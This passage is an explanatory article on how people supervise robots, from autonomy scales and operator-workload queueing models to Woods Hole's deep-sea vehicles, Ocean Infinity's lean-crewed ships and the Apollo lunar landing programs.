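# Human supervision of robots in the deep sea, space, aviation and war, and why full autonomy has stayed rare

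## Degrees of autonomy and forms of human supervision

Human supervision of robots means directing, watching, advising or taking over from machines that can do part of a task by themselves. Engineers have the longest experience of it in the deep sea, in space, in the air and on the battlefield, where it is hard to keep people alive. Most of the machines working in these places still have a person who sets the goals, follows progress or takes the controls. These had seemed like the places where machines would first work without operators, because sending people there is dangerous and expensive, and signals often arrive late or not at all.

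The best-known statement of this puzzle is *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), by David Mindell, an engineer and historian at MIT. In the MIT News interview *Robots and us*, Mindell pointed to "40 years' worth of examples" and said he expected cars to keep their drivers too. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in many US cities. Whether they contradict his expectation depends partly on what counts as driverless, because someone elsewhere may be watching or on call even when the driver's seat is empty.

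### Four arrangements between person and machine

Teleoperation is continuous control of a machine's movements by a person at a distance. Sheridan (1989), an MIT engineer, described it as an extension of human sensing and handling through a communication link to artificial sensors and actuators (the motors and joints that move things). The operator checks and corrects the machine's movements many times a minute. Latency directly impairs this control by delaying either what the operator sees or the commands that reach the machine.

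In supervisory control, a person sets goals and limits, monitors the work and intervenes when needed, while a computer runs the moment-to-moment control loops. For example, to remove a nut from a bolt with an experimental arm at MIT in the late 1970s, the operator placed the arm on the nut, recorded the position and entered a short program. The program made the arm grip the nut, turn it half a circle and pull outward slightly. If the resistance exceeded a set limit, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go, moved back and began again. If the resistance stayed below the limit, the nut had come free and the program ended. The operator chose the nut and the force limit and could take over at any moment, while the computer controlled the turning.

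Remote assistance requires even less of the person, who answers a machine's questions or approves its plan without steering it. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary for automated cars from the engineers' association SAE International, describes a driverless car stopping for an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over. An assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to continue, and the car does all the driving. SAE International distinguishes this from remote driving, in which a distant person brakes and steers in real time, and does not count remote driving as automation.

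A machine is fully autonomous when no person directs it, monitors it or stands by to help while it does its task. "Driverless" (or "uncrewed") means only that no person aboard is in control. A drone flown by a pilot on another continent is uncrewed, as is a driverless taxi that contacts remote staff for help, but neither is fully autonomous. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" partly because popular usage obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help for important functions.

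One machine can switch between several of these arrangements in an afternoon. A delivery vehicle on a closed campus, another of the standard's examples, drives itself until a part fails, then parks at the roadside. That stop is its minimal risk condition, the safe state a vehicle reaches by itself when it cannot go on. A remote driver then teleoperates it back to the yard.

### The ten-level scale and its revision

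Because these arrangements have no sharp boundaries between them, engineers have long wanted a scale. The most influential one comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their arms. The scale assigns each system a level of automation, from the person making all the decisions to the computer making them all. The table paraphrases the version that became standard in 2000.

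| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Decide and do everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choose and act |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choose and act |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Follow it or ignore it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approve or refuse |
| 6 | Acts after a set time unless the person objects | Veto in time |
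| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Read the report |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request | Ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its program selects the event for reporting | Wait for news |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is easy to overlook but probably matters most in practice. If the supervisor is distracted or the radio link has failed, a level 5 machine waits for approval, while a level 6 machine goes ahead because no one has objected.

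The scale is limited because it has only one dimension, and Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the published levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced it with four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each to a different degree. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do and can give them new work coordinating with the machine, where designers had expected it only to reduce their work.

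The taxi and the bag show why a single rating misleads. While the taxi cruises, all four functions rate high: its sensors collect the data, and its software identifies the other cars, picks a path and follows it. When it stops for the bag, gathering information still rates high because the assistant sees only what the car's cameras supply. Analysis drops to low because the assistant works out what the object is, and deciding drops too because the assistant gives the instruction to drive over it. Acting stays high throughout. An average would put the taxi near the middle of the scale, which fits neither situation. It would also hide the fact that the taxi needs a person to identify the object and decide what to do, but not to drive.

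### The levels of driving automation

SAE International has a separate scale for cars, which sorts driving systems into six levels by who handles steering and speed, who watches the road and responds to it, and who deals with a failure (the "fallback"). The scale also covers the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and hours for which the maker designed the system.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
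|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Shared: the system does one of the two | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

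Below level 3, the driver must supervise constantly. At level 3, the driver may stop watching but must respond if the system requests a takeover, in which a person takes control from the automation. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. From level 4 upward, the car must reach a minimal risk condition without human help.

A system's level records what its maker designed it to do, and SAE International states that no set of tests can establish it. A level 3 design relies on a driver who is ready to take over, and the system remains level 3 even if that driver falls asleep. A higher level is also not always harder to achieve, although people often read the levels as a ranking. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at level 4 for decades, and their task is far easier than that of a level 3 system in mixed traffic and bad weather.

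Even level 5, "full driving automation", falls short of full autonomy as defined above. The levels describe who performs the driving task, and giving remote advice does not count as performing it. The standard lists the remote assistant as a possible role at both levels 4 and 5. A company can therefore correctly describe a level 4 taxi service as driverless while employing staff to respond remotely to the cars' requests for help.

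### In, on and out of the loop

People debating weapons often use looser terms to describe a person's position relative to the machine's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a person *in* the loop, the machine waits for a human decision before it acts. With a person *on* the loop, the machine acts by itself while somebody watches and can stop it. With the person *out of* the loop, nobody can intervene before the action takes effect.

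On the ten-level scale, levels 1 to 5 keep a person in the loop and level 6 puts the person on the loop. Level 7 is ambiguous because a report after the fact is useful if the action is slow or reversible, but useless if the action took half a second and destroyed something. The terms also apply to particular decisions rather than to a whole system. The remote assistant is in the loop for the decision about the bag, but not for the one about a pedestrian who steps off the kerb a moment later, when there is no time to ask.

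Psychologists who study automation use "out of the loop" differently, to describe a supervisor who is present and formally in charge but has lost track of what the machine is doing. Such a person can have the legal authority and technical means to intervene and still be unable to do it well.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Much of the economic case for supervised robots rests on the supervision ratio, here the number of machines per person on duty. One operator per robot saves lives in a minefield but saves little labour. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a simple estimate that they called fan-out. It needs two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps making acceptable progress after its operator turns away. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to set it going again. One robot takes up this share of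 the operator's time:

interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

Fan-out is the inverse of that share, which simplifies to:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot runs alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help. It takes up a tenth of the operator's time, so fan-out is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10 robots. Halving the help to 30 seconds raises fan-out to 19, and so does doubling the time alone to 18 minutes. A better interface can therefore raise fan-out as much as a more capable robot can. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, the time it runs alone, without getting any more work done.

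Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* uses a variant that divides the time a robot is active by the interaction time. A car moves only while someone steers it, so the two times are nearly equal and one person can drive one car. A factory robot may take a day to set up and then run for months. For the robot in the example, the variant gives 9 instead of 10 if the robot stands still during its minute of help. The two answers are compatible because, of the ten robots in the operator's care, nine are moving while one gets help.

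Real operators manage fewer robots, partly because of how people work. Olsen and Wood split interaction time into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem, and entering the command. The first two tend to take longer as the team grows. If they stretch the minute of help to a minute and a half, fan-out in the example falls from 10 to 7. Users in their experiments also stepped in early, because they saw a dead end ahead or did not trust the robot to get out of trouble. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) summarises the results as showing that the benefit of extra simulated robots levelled off at about eight.

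Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, also found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots one operator can handle. The robot's ability sets only an upper limit, and the real number falls further below it the more the operator misjudges what the robot can do. The formula is still useful for a first estimate. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone inspection, used it to choose a fleet size from measured times. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Roughly half of those calls were take-offs after charging, which took the pilot 5 seconds each; the rest were periods of manual control, which took 38 seconds, or route changes, which took 51. These times give a fleet of between nine and twelve drones per pilot.

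The formula ignores queues because it assumes that each robot needs help just as the operator finishes with the previous one. In practice, robots can need help at the same time and have to wait. Suppose the ten robots in the example run for 9 minutes and need 1 minute of help on average, with random variation in both. The standard queueing model for one repairer and several machines then gives an average wait of two minutes before help begins. On average, about seven and a half robots are moving instead of nine, even though the operator is idle for a sixth of the shift. If all ten need help at once, the last one waits nine minutes. With five robots, the average wait falls to about half a minute.

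Larger operations soften this by pooling their staff, so that any free operator takes the next call. Call centres plan such pools with the Erlang C formula, which gives the probability that a caller has to wait:

$$P = \frac{\frac{A^N}{N!}\cdot\frac{N}{N-A}}{\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\frac{A^i}{i!}+\frac{A^N}{N!}\cdot\frac{N}{N-A}}$$

Here *N* is the number of operators and *A* is the load, which is the average number of calls divided by the number one operator can answer in the same time. A few spare operators make waiting much less common. When there is enough work to fill eight operators, 41% of callers wait if there are ten operators, but only 14% wait if there are twelve.

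Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applied the method to a United States in which every car drives itself. Goodall assumed one five-minute call to a remote operator per 397 hours of driving, a rate from the driverless-taxi company Waymo's 2018 tests in California. About 12 million vehicles would be on the road at any moment, and 19,072 operators working in shifts could support the whole country. If a police lockdown stopped all of the roughly 147,000 vehicles on the road in Boston at once, they would produce nearly eight requests for every operator in the country.

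Erlang C applies only if cars run into trouble independently of one another, and a shared cause breaks that assumption. This happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut darkened nearly a third of the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a human to confirm first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and a spike in requests created a backlog. The delayed answers added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that stalled taxis were blocking other taxis, so operators might have had to free particular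 cars first, which simple queue models don't account for.

Companies can plan for such surges, but doing so is expensive. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) modelled a driverless taxi fleet whose calls for help come in bunches, using New York taxi mileage and the 2018 test record of Cruise, then a rival of Waymo. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, even the most extreme bunching required at most one operator per car, and possibly far fewer. That is a weak guarantee for a small fleet, since an ordinary taxi firm already pays for one driver per car.

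The other remedy is to have machines request help less often. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) models robots that can either join the queue for the operator or "balk" and try to continue alone, and it accounts for the failures that balking may cause. Waymo made a similar trade-off after the blackout. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. It is now sending the cars information about power cuts so that, when traffic lights are out, more cars rely on the software's judgment alone and cross without waiting for an answer.

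## Deep-sea vehicles with and without a cable

Sea water absorbs radio waves within metres, so a machine on the deep seabed has neither satellite positioning nor a radio link. People who want to work there can go down themselves, lower a robot on a cable, or release one that moves without a cable and communicates by sound. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) in Massachusetts operates a vehicle of each kind, sometimes from the same ship.

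Alvin is a submersible that carries scientists to the bottom. Jason receives power and continuous commands from the ship through a fibre-optic cable. Sentry swims freely on battery power, following a course that its operators program before the dive. According to WHOI's *AUV Sentry*, Sentry generally surveys at night, and Alvin's team uses the new map to plan the next morning's dive. Sentry has made Alvin's short time on the bottom more productive but has not replaced the submersible.

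### Jason's control van

Pilots teleoperated Jason from a van on the ship's back deck. Mindell (2015) joined the laboratory as a junior engineer in the late 1980s and describes the van from experience in *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries*, an excerpt from *Our Robots, Ourselves*. The van had three control stations under a wall of five or six monitors. The pilot flew the vehicle, an engineer monitored its systems and ran the cable winch, and a navigator kept track of the ship, the cable, Jason, and Medea, a small camera sled above Jason. The navigator could also move the ship a few metres with one click. A fourth person changed the videotapes and kept the log. The chief scientist usually sat directly behind the pilot and directed the dive, and the van had room for ten or twenty other scientists, engineers, students and film-makers.

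So one robot occupied four people, not counting the scientists, partly because it did so little by itself. Its onboard computer could switch lights and instruments, turn on the thrusters and do some housekeeping. Even when Jason held a constant depth "automatically", the depth reading went up the cable, a computer on the ship worked out the correction, and the command went back down. Mindell does not say why the correction was computed on the ship, but the cable makes the choice easy to understand. Light crosses six kilometres of fibre in about 30 millionths of a second, so a computer on the ship can react almost as fast as one on the vehicle, and engineers can reach it. Dana Yoerger, who wrote the navigation display, modified it constantly during cruises.

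The cable also produced telepresence, the sense of being at a distant place. Mindell recalls that when somebody bumped a chair in the van, people briefly believed that the robot had hit a rock. He attributes this sense of presence as much to the conversation in the room as to the pictures, which were no better than old colour television. Scientists in the van could argue about a shipwreck or a hot spring while looking at it, and in Mindell's view crewed submersibles could never match that. Mindell is an enthusiast who worked there, but he identifies a benefit of remote control unrelated to safety or cost, which is that many more people could take part in a dive.

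### One Sentry dive

A vehicle without a cable can't be controlled this way. WHOI's first vehicle of this type was ABE, the Autonomous Benthic Explorer. Yoerger designed it with the engineers Al Bradley and Barrie Walden, and the three later designed Sentry. ABE looked for hydrothermal vents in stages. It first traced chemicals in the water from high above the seabed, then mapped a smaller area from lower down, and finally took photographs near the bottom. ABE worked alone during its dives, but after each stage scientists on the ship processed the data and chose the next target.

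Sentry follows the same pattern, but its operators can also intervene during the dive. *At Sea With Sentry* (Lindzey, 2020) describes this work from the view of a WHOI software engineer who stood watch over the vehicle for two to five hours a day. Even on a perfect dive, someone has to step in twice, to correct Sentry's position and to order it home.

Sentry begins its dive with extra weights that make it sink at about 0.6 metres per second, because swimming down would waste battery power. At that speed, descending 4,000 metres takes nearly two hours. When a sonar detects the seabed, Sentry drops the weights and becomes neutrally buoyant, neither sinking nor rising.

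Sentry's position estimate may be wrong by hundreds of metres by the time it nears the bottom. It has satellite positioning at the surface, but the control software does not use it. The software assumes that the vehicle started exactly where the survey begins and did not drift on the way down. Sonar can measure the vehicle's speed over the ground only within about 100 metres of the bottom. The ship tracks a beacon on the vehicle by sound. The survey plan starts with a few right-angle turns, and the operator compares the corners in the ship's record of Sentry's path with those in Sentry's own record. The operator types in the difference and sends it down by sound, and Sentry then follows its survey lines to within about 10 metres.

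A computer could do this, and Lindzey writes that automating it was on the wish list, but developer time was short. The problem is also harder than it looks, because the ship's position fixes jump about. A vehicle that followed every jump would swim ragged lines, and even spacing matters more for a map than exact coordinates.

Sentry then swims its programmed lines for 8 to more than 20 hours. The plan ends with a holding pattern near the seabed until the ship is in place. Waiting at the surface would be more dangerous because of waves, currents and other ships, and the acoustic link fails there once the transducers bob out of the water. When the ship is ready, the operator orders Sentry to drop its remaining weights, and it floats up at about 1 metre per second. Somebody may then use a joystick to steer it the last few hundred metres across the surface to the ship.

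Sentry would cost millions to replace and WHOI has only one, so the engineers gave it several independent ways to release the ascent weights:

- The operator sends a command through the acoustic modem and the vehicle's software. This is the normal method.
- The operator sends a command on another channel to two transponders with their own batteries. Each can drop both weights without the main computer, one with a motor and the other by running current through a wire until it corrodes, which takes up to half an hour.
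- The software ends the mission if the battery falls below 9%, a critical program stops or the vehicle runs out of lines to follow.
- A timer in the transponders runs out, which works even if every other computer has failed.

Surfacing is Sentry's equivalent of a minimal risk condition, and the vehicle can do it without human help. A person chooses when it surfaces so that the crew can recover it in good condition and without a search.

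### Faults that the watch caught

Lindzey also describes three dives on which a person saved the vehicle or the survey. On one, a single corrupted bit in a sensor reading made Sentry's position estimate unstable, and the vehicle went off course. The watchstander recognised the problem and intervened.

On another dive, Sentry could not hold its programmed height at 1 metre per second. The operators lowered the speed, which switched the vehicle to a different control method, and it followed its survey lines again. It completed only part of the survey, but the ship's crew did not have to recover it in the middle of the night. After the dive, the engineers found that a motor moving one of the fins had failed.

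The third fault had occurred repeatedly on the cruise during which Lindzey was writing. Noisy sonar data made Sentry detect the seabed too early and drop its descent weights in mid-water. The vehicle then tried to follow a bottom that its sonar could not detect, and the software could not always determine whether it was too close to the seabed to get a reading or too far away. Anyone watching the descent could tell which it was, and the operator ordered the vehicle to drive down.

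In each case the person had information from outside the failing part. The runaway is the clearest example, because the software was steering by a faulty estimate while the ship had its own fix on the beacon. A programmer could write a check for any one of these faults once it had happened, but Lindzey argues for keeping people because the team was still discovering new kinds of failure after 550 dives, a large number for such a vehicle. The three cases do not show how often a dive would have failed without a person on watch.

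### What sound can carry

The watchstander works from very little information. Every minute, Sentry sends a 64-byte message with its depth, height above the bottom, heading, speed and estimated position. They can request other messages of the same size, for instance to check the fins or confirm that the camera is taking pictures.

The modem can carry more than this. At its highest rate, it sends about 2,048 bytes in a transmission of about 15 seconds, so an image of one megabyte needs about two hours:

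1,000,000 bytes ÷ 2,048 bytes × 15 seconds ≈ 7,300 seconds

Sending the same image in 64-byte messages, one a minute, would take eleven days. Latency is a smaller problem. Sound travels through sea water at about 1,500 metres per second, so a message from 9.5 kilometres away, the longest range on Lindzey's cruise, takes about six seconds to arrive. That delay in each direction prevents an operator from steering a vehicle around a rock, but it hardly matters for an order to slow down.

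Lindzey's main project at the time was software to use the idle capacity. *CoExploration for Adaptive AUV Survey*, by Lindzey, Jakuba and colleagues, describes a set of tools they developed for this with funding from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The tools were meant to let scientists examine results during a dive and choose the next target at once, whereas ABE's scientists had needed another dive.

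The tools first send a rough version of everything, then let a person request more detail. For maps, they divide the seabed into blocks of 8 by 8 cells, and a block of smooth ground takes 80 bytes. A square kilometre needs about 61 blocks if the cells are 16 metres wide, and the modem could send these in some 36 seconds at its highest rate. If the cells are 1 metre wide, it needs 15,625 blocks and two and a half hours. Photographs are also sent in rough form first. A small picture, 480 by 360 pixels, becomes usable after about 3,600 bytes, or 40 seconds of sending, though the complete file is nearly six times larger.

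In February 2022, the team had Sentry pick out chemical signs of hydrothermal activity on the East Pacific Rise and report them to the ship. That June, near Hawaii, they tried the full method on NUI (Nereid Under-Ice), a vehicle that can run untethered or trail a hair-thin optical fibre. According to NOAA Ocean Exploration, a wreck was found on a sonar map, surveyed again with a camera and confirmed in the photographs, all in real time during one dive.

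Lindzey and colleagues report more problems with the same dive. The "wrecks" were two sunken cars. The ship was off to one side, the sound link was poor, and the map that arrived during the survey was too incomplete to show the cars. NUI had to move closer to the ship to send the rest. Pilots using the fibre had meanwhile searched by eye and found only one car. On the finished map, the cars were invisible with cells wider than 2 metres and easy to tell from noise only with 1-metre cells. The operators ordered a camera survey across the second suspicious spot and requested a picture from when they thought NUI had passed over it. Something was visible in one corner, so they requested earlier pictures until they found the car. The method still avoided a recovery, a maintenance stop and a second launch, but it needed an expert to keep track of what had arrived and decide what to request next.

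Software could take over more of this judgment. The University of Rhode Island quotes Adam Soule, director of the Ocean Exploration Cooperative Institute, as saying that people are needed "right now" to distil one vehicle's data into orders for another, and that the plan is to automate this step. Lindzey and colleagues say such work has advanced slowly because testing in the deep ocean is expensive and simulators do not yet reproduce enough of its detail for results to transfer directly. They suggest introducing autonomy in stages, with people at first labelling data or approving the robot's proposals.

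### What "retasking" means

Two sources from WHOI differ on how far Sentry's operators can change its mission during a dive. The National Deep Submergence Facility, which is based at WHOI, says in *Dive with Sentry* that the acoustic link can be used to "retask the vehicle while on the bottom". Thierauf (2025), in *Deployment and Development of a Cognitive Teleoreactive Framework for Deep Sea Autonomy*, calls real-time retasking of objectives infeasible with the existing controller, MC.

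The two statements concern different kinds of command. Operators can change Sentry's speed and height, end the dive, or shift the whole survey pattern sideways, sometimes to keep it away from Jason's work site, but they cannot add a new area to survey or a new zone to avoid. Lindzey confirms in a footnote that the team had no good way to send a new plan but could move the existing one anywhere.

MC follows a list of steps that experts write before the dive, and it had done so reliably on more than 700 dives. Thierauf criticises it for being unable to depart from that list. If a sensor picks up a plume from a hydrothermal vent while the vehicle is ahead of schedule, MC cannot use the spare time to investigate. It also cannot report why it did something odd, or work around a failure. WHOI earlier described Sentry as able to change tasks when it finds something interesting, but according to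 Thierauf this has required specialised programs that do not carry over to other missions.

Thierauf's replacement, DINOS-R, starts from goals. Its library lists the preconditions and results of each behaviour, and the planner chains behaviours together until they reach the goal. In March 2025, the team tested it on Sentry's dive 768, specifying only a survey of one zone and a return to the surface. The planner generated the descent, calibration, survey and ascent in the right order. It added a magnetometer calibration because the library listed that as a precondition for using the instrument.

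People then overruled the planner twice before the launch. They removed the magnetometer step as unnecessary for this dive, and for safety they replaced the planner's survey path with one from an earlier dive. About 30 minutes before the survey was due to end, they used sound to send a new goal, which was to be ready for recovery. DINOS-R produced the steps for this itself, and Sentry came up safely. The test showed that operators can change a goal at depth, but the new goal was to come up early, which MC can already do by aborting. Nobody added a survey area in mid-dive, which Thierauf says MC cannot do, and Sentry did not follow a path computed by the planner.

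DINOS-R would still have human operators even if it worked perfectly. Thierauf expects operators to insert new steps during a mission, and scientists to plan missions themselves through a web page. A more capable planner would let them give commands such as "survey this zone" instead of the speeds and offsets they send now.

Sentry's limits are common among untethered vehicles. According to *NemeSys* (2025), such vehicles generally carry out fixed missions or need a cable or slow acoustic channels to make changes. The operator of the research fleet in *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (2025) can monitor every vehicle by sound but so far can only send a command to abort.

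### Moving the watch away from the vehicle

The acoustic link also has a limited range, so a research ship with more than twenty scientists aboard may spend the night following Sentry when it could be collecting samples elsewhere. Jakuba, Kaiser and colleagues (2018), in *Toward an Autonomous Communications Relay for Deep-Water Scientific AUV Operations*, tested a substitute for the ship on the Mid-Atlantic Ridge. A Wave Glider, an uncrewed surface craft propelled by waves, floated above Sentry and relayed its messages by satellite. Software on the ship sent the craft a new position every ten minutes, based on where Sentry would go next.

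The Wave Glider tended Sentry on 15 of 17 dives and freed the ship for four to six hours on each typical dive. Its relay let the watchstanders keep monitoring Sentry after the ship left the site. On one dive of nearly 36 hours, the ship spent 16 hours away, part of it 20 kilometres off. Sentry mapped 37.5% more seabed on that dive than two ordinary dives would have covered. Its position was less accurate while the ship was away, because the ship was no longer tracking the beacon. When the team removed most of the ship's fixes from an earlier dive's data, Sentry's calculated position moved by up to 20 metres, though the map looked the same.

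Once messages go by satellite, the person reading them can also be on land. The Ocean Exploration Cooperative Institute's *National Ocean Exploration Forum Report*, on a meeting in October 2024, distinguishes two stages. In telepresence, people ashore watch and advise while most decisions stay on the ship. In tele-operations, they control the vessel or vehicle fully or in part. NOAA runs its uncrewed survey boats from a ship, from a ship and a shore centre together, or from shore alone. At the meeting, Captain William Mowitt of NOAA said one such boat costs about $1 million a year and adds about $2.2 million worth of survey productivity.

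According to the same report, companies have moved ashore faster than scientists because industrial surveys are routine and repeatable, whereas exploration changes direction with each discovery. Companies should therefore have the best chance of running ships with nobody aboard.

### Ocean Infinity's crewless ships

In 2020, the seabed-survey company Ocean Infinity announced a fleet called Armada. It would consist of fifteen robotic vessels that needed neither people on board nor another ship nearby. Mariners in Texas and England would control them by satellite, and the vessels would be ready by the end of that year. Ocean Infinity then ordered eight larger ships, which would sail with a skeleton crew at first and with nobody later. By January 2025, when Fowler (2025), in *Advances in Commercial Deployment of Multi-AUV and Remotely Operated Vessels*, presented the company's fleet in Tokyo,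 the dates and the crews had changed:

| Length | Early plan | Plan or status in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 and 36 metres | Nobody aboard, working by early 2021 | Four 21-metre vessels with no crew due in 2026, five 36-metre vessels with optional crew due in 2025 |
| 78 metres | Skeleton crew at first, nobody later | Eight with small crews, in service in 2024 |
| 86 metres | Not yet announced | Six with small crews, in service in 2025 |

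Ocean Infinity took delivery of the last of its fourteen large ships in December 2025, when twelve were already working (Schuler, 2025, *Ocean Infinity Completes Ambitious 14-Vessel Armada Fleet*). All fourteen are "lean-crewed", meaning that they still carry people, but fewer than a conventional ship. The crewless vessels that the company had first promised were delayed by four years or more.

Much of the specialist work has nevertheless moved to land. Haagensen, an Ocean Infinity executive, writes in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* (2026) that staff ashore now control survey instruments, place sensors on the seabed, watch for marine mammals and check the data. According to *Ocean Infinity showcases maritime technology* in Ocean News & Technology, a British minister visiting the company's operations centre in 2026 used a robot arm, with little guidance,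 to move an instrument on the seabed off Norway.

Fowler listed the remaining obstacles to ships with nobody aboard: international rules, security, and the need for robots that can launch, recover and maintain the equipment. The rules are changing slowly. Offshore Engineer's *Autonomy Offshore* (2026) reports that the International Maritime Organization's first code for autonomous ships, which is voluntary, took effect in July 2026, and that a mandatory version is expected in 2032. Smaller craft in national waters come under domestic law and are advancing faster.

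Handling the vehicles may prove the harder obstacle. In its search for the missing airliner MH370, Ocean Infinity launched untethered vehicles from one of the 78-metre ships, Armada 7806. Crew or machinery must put such vehicles in the water, lift them out and prepare them for the next dive. In 2018, the company ran eight at once from a single ship, and launching and recovering them became a bottleneck. Ocean Infinity's *Conclusion of the search for Malaysian Airlines flight MH370* (2026) reports that the company has searched more than 140,000 square kilometres of seabed over 151 days at sea since 2018, without finding the aircraft.

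Some offshore vessels sail without a crew. According to Kongsberg, Reach Remote works hundreds of kilometres from land with no crew aboard. Most of its jobs have been surveys and inspections that involve no physical contact, and repair work is still on trial. Ocean Infinity also operates uncrewed coastal surveillance vessels in the Middle East, several at a time from one control centre. People on shore monitor the vessels and step in when necessary.

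Haagensen goes further and argues that removing every person was never the right goal, since a small crew with support from shore is sometimes the best arrangement. The company has an interest in this view because it missed its own target, and a year and a half earlier Fowler had told the Tokyo audience that full autonomy of large vessels was "within sight". But the economic argument does not depend on removing the whole crew. Gilissen (2026), in *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet*, sees the industry starting to move from one operator per vessel to one operator for several, which would save labour even if every vessel still had a supervisor.

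### Gliders, floats and vehicles under ice

Some ocean machines work for days or months with hardly any supervision. The simplest are the profiling floats of Argo, an international programme with about 4,000 of them at sea. A float has no propeller and drifts at about 1,000 metres for most of a ten-day cycle. It then sinks to 2,000 metres, rises to the surface while measuring temperature and salinity, and sends the results by satellite. Between surfacings it is fully autonomous, because nobody can follow or reach it.

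An underwater glider changes its buoyancy to sink and rise, and its wings turn part of that movement into slow forward travel. It can stay at sea for months. In open water it usually surfaces every few hours, and a pilot on shore can then read its data and send a new course. The glider is therefore fully autonomous underwater and under supervisory control at the surface. Propeller-driven vehicles can work in a similar way. Jakuba and colleagues mention the Tethys class, which is launched from shore and operates for weeks, surfacing briefly to send data.

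A glider under sea ice cannot surface to fix its position or receive orders. It can calculate its position from low-frequency sound sources, which gliders in Baffin Bay picked up 400 to 500 kilometres away in 2010. Low frequencies travel far but carry little data, so people on shore learn almost nothing until the glider returns. NUI, by contrast, can trail its optical fibre under the ice, which lets pilots see through its cameras and control it directly.

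These machines show that robots in the deep sea do not always need a supervisor. A float can work without one because it has one task, little to collide with and no discoveries to pursue, and if it fails, thousands of others continue the measurements. Sentry, by contrast, flies a few metres above rough ground on some dives, and losing it would end the programme's mapping until WHOI could pay for another.

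By the fan-out formula, one person could look after 14,401 floats if each ran for ten days and then needed one minute of attention. The figure is high mostly because a float does so little. Olsen and Goodrich noted the same distortion in slow robots.

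## Astronauts and computers in the control of spacecraft

The Apollo lunar module took two astronauts from lunar orbit to the surface. Its commander had about four minutes between first seeing the landing site and touching down, whereas Sentry's operators have hours to notice a fault. A computer ran throughout the descent, but the commander chose the final spot on all six landings, from 1969 to 1972.

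Mindell told MIT News that people originally expected Moon flights to be fully automatic, with the astronauts as passengers. In his view the computer instead gave them "true control over the landing", which put Apollo near the middle of Sheridan's ten-level scale.

### Why the crew got a role

Test pilots and astronauts wanted to be more than "spam in a can", according to WorldCat's summary of *Digital Apollo*, Mindell's history of the Apollo computer. The historian Slava Gerovitch recounts on Serious Science that American astronauts insisted on controlling the release of their capsule's backup parachute and got their way, while Soviet cosmonauts proposed the same thing without success.

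*Human Lunar Landing Experience On Project Apollo* (Eppler, 2019) also gives engineering reasons for keeping the pilot in control. Radio signals took 1.25 seconds each way, and an emergency abort ordered from Houston could have taken 20 seconds. The best pictures of the Apollo 16 site showed nothing smaller than about 20 metres, so nobody could tell the computer in advance where the boulders were. Cheatham's NASA technical note, *Lunar Module Pilot Control Considerations*, therefore has the pilot inspect the site, change it if necessary and steer through the guidance system.

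### The descent, program by program

The braking program, number 63, started the main engine when the spacecraft was about 15 kilometres above the Moon and 460 kilometres short of the landing site, moving at about 1.7 kilometres per second. The computer then controlled the engine and thrusters for eight or nine minutes. The windows faced away from the Moon for most of this time, so the astronauts checked their instruments against printed figures for an ideal descent.

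The astronauts also decided which data the computer could use. The computer estimated altitude as if the Moon were a smooth sphere, and its estimate could be far off. Once the landing radar detected the surface, the crew and Houston compared the radar's altitude with the computer's, and the computer used the radar's figure only after an astronaut typed in an approval. The rules required the crew to abort if they didn't have good radar data.

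At about 2,100 metres, program 64 tipped the craft towards the vertical, and the commander saw the landing site for the first time. The computer displayed an angle, the co-pilot read it aloud, and the commander looked through the matching mark on a scale etched into both panes of the window to see where the craft was going to land. One click of the hand controller moved the target half a degree forward or back, or two degrees sideways. The computer then worked out a new path and flew it.

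The crew originally had three programs to choose from for the last stretch:

- Program 65 landed automatically. It cancelled any sideways movement and descended at 0.9 metres per second until touchdown.
- Program 66 split the work. The commander tilted the craft to move it across the ground and clicked a switch to change the rate of descent by 0.3 metres per second at a time. The computer adjusted the throttle to match and held the craft steady.
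- Program 67 gave the commander the throttle as well.

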